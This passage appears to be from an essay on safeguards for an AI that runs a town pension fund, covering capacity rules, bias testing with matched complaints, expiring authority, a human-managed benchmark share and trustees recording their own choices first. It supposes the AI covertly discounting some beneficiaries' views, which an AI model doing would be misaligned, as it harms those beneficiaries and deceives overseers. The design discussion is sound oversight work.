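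A second rule would bar the AI from judging its beneficiaries' mental capacity. It would have to treat every adult as competent unless a court had ruled otherwise, though it could report a concern and briefly hold a suspicious payment. The rule would be harder to enforce if the AI gave some beneficiaries' views less weight without saying so. Testers could check for this by giving copies of the AI the same complaint, once from a 45-year-old accountant and once from an 80-year-old cleaner. If the AI took the accountant's complaint more seriously, that would be evidence of a breach.

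The AI's authority could also expire every five years unless the members voted to renew it. In a guardianship, by contrast, the ward often has to ask for it to end. But a renewal vote would be a formality if the members had no alternative.

The town could have human managers run a tenth of the fund permanently. If they earned one percentage point a year less than the AI, the whole fund's annual return would be a tenth of a point lower. The town would keep some trained staff, a standard for judging the AI, and a successor if the members voted to stop it. Running a tenth of the fund might not prepare the staff to run all of it, so they would also need to practise taking over the rest.

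A more cautious design would have the AI set out the options and their risks and leave the choice to human trustees. This resembles the supported decision-making that reformers recommend in place of guardianship. However, the trustees might accept every recommendation the AI makes, in which case the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

Support might not preserve their skills either. The software in the Polish study only marked spots on a screen and left every decision to the doctor. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying remedies such as "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they rely on a machine. The pension trustees could write down their own choice and their reasons before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would give them some practice, and the town would have a record of how often they changed their minds.
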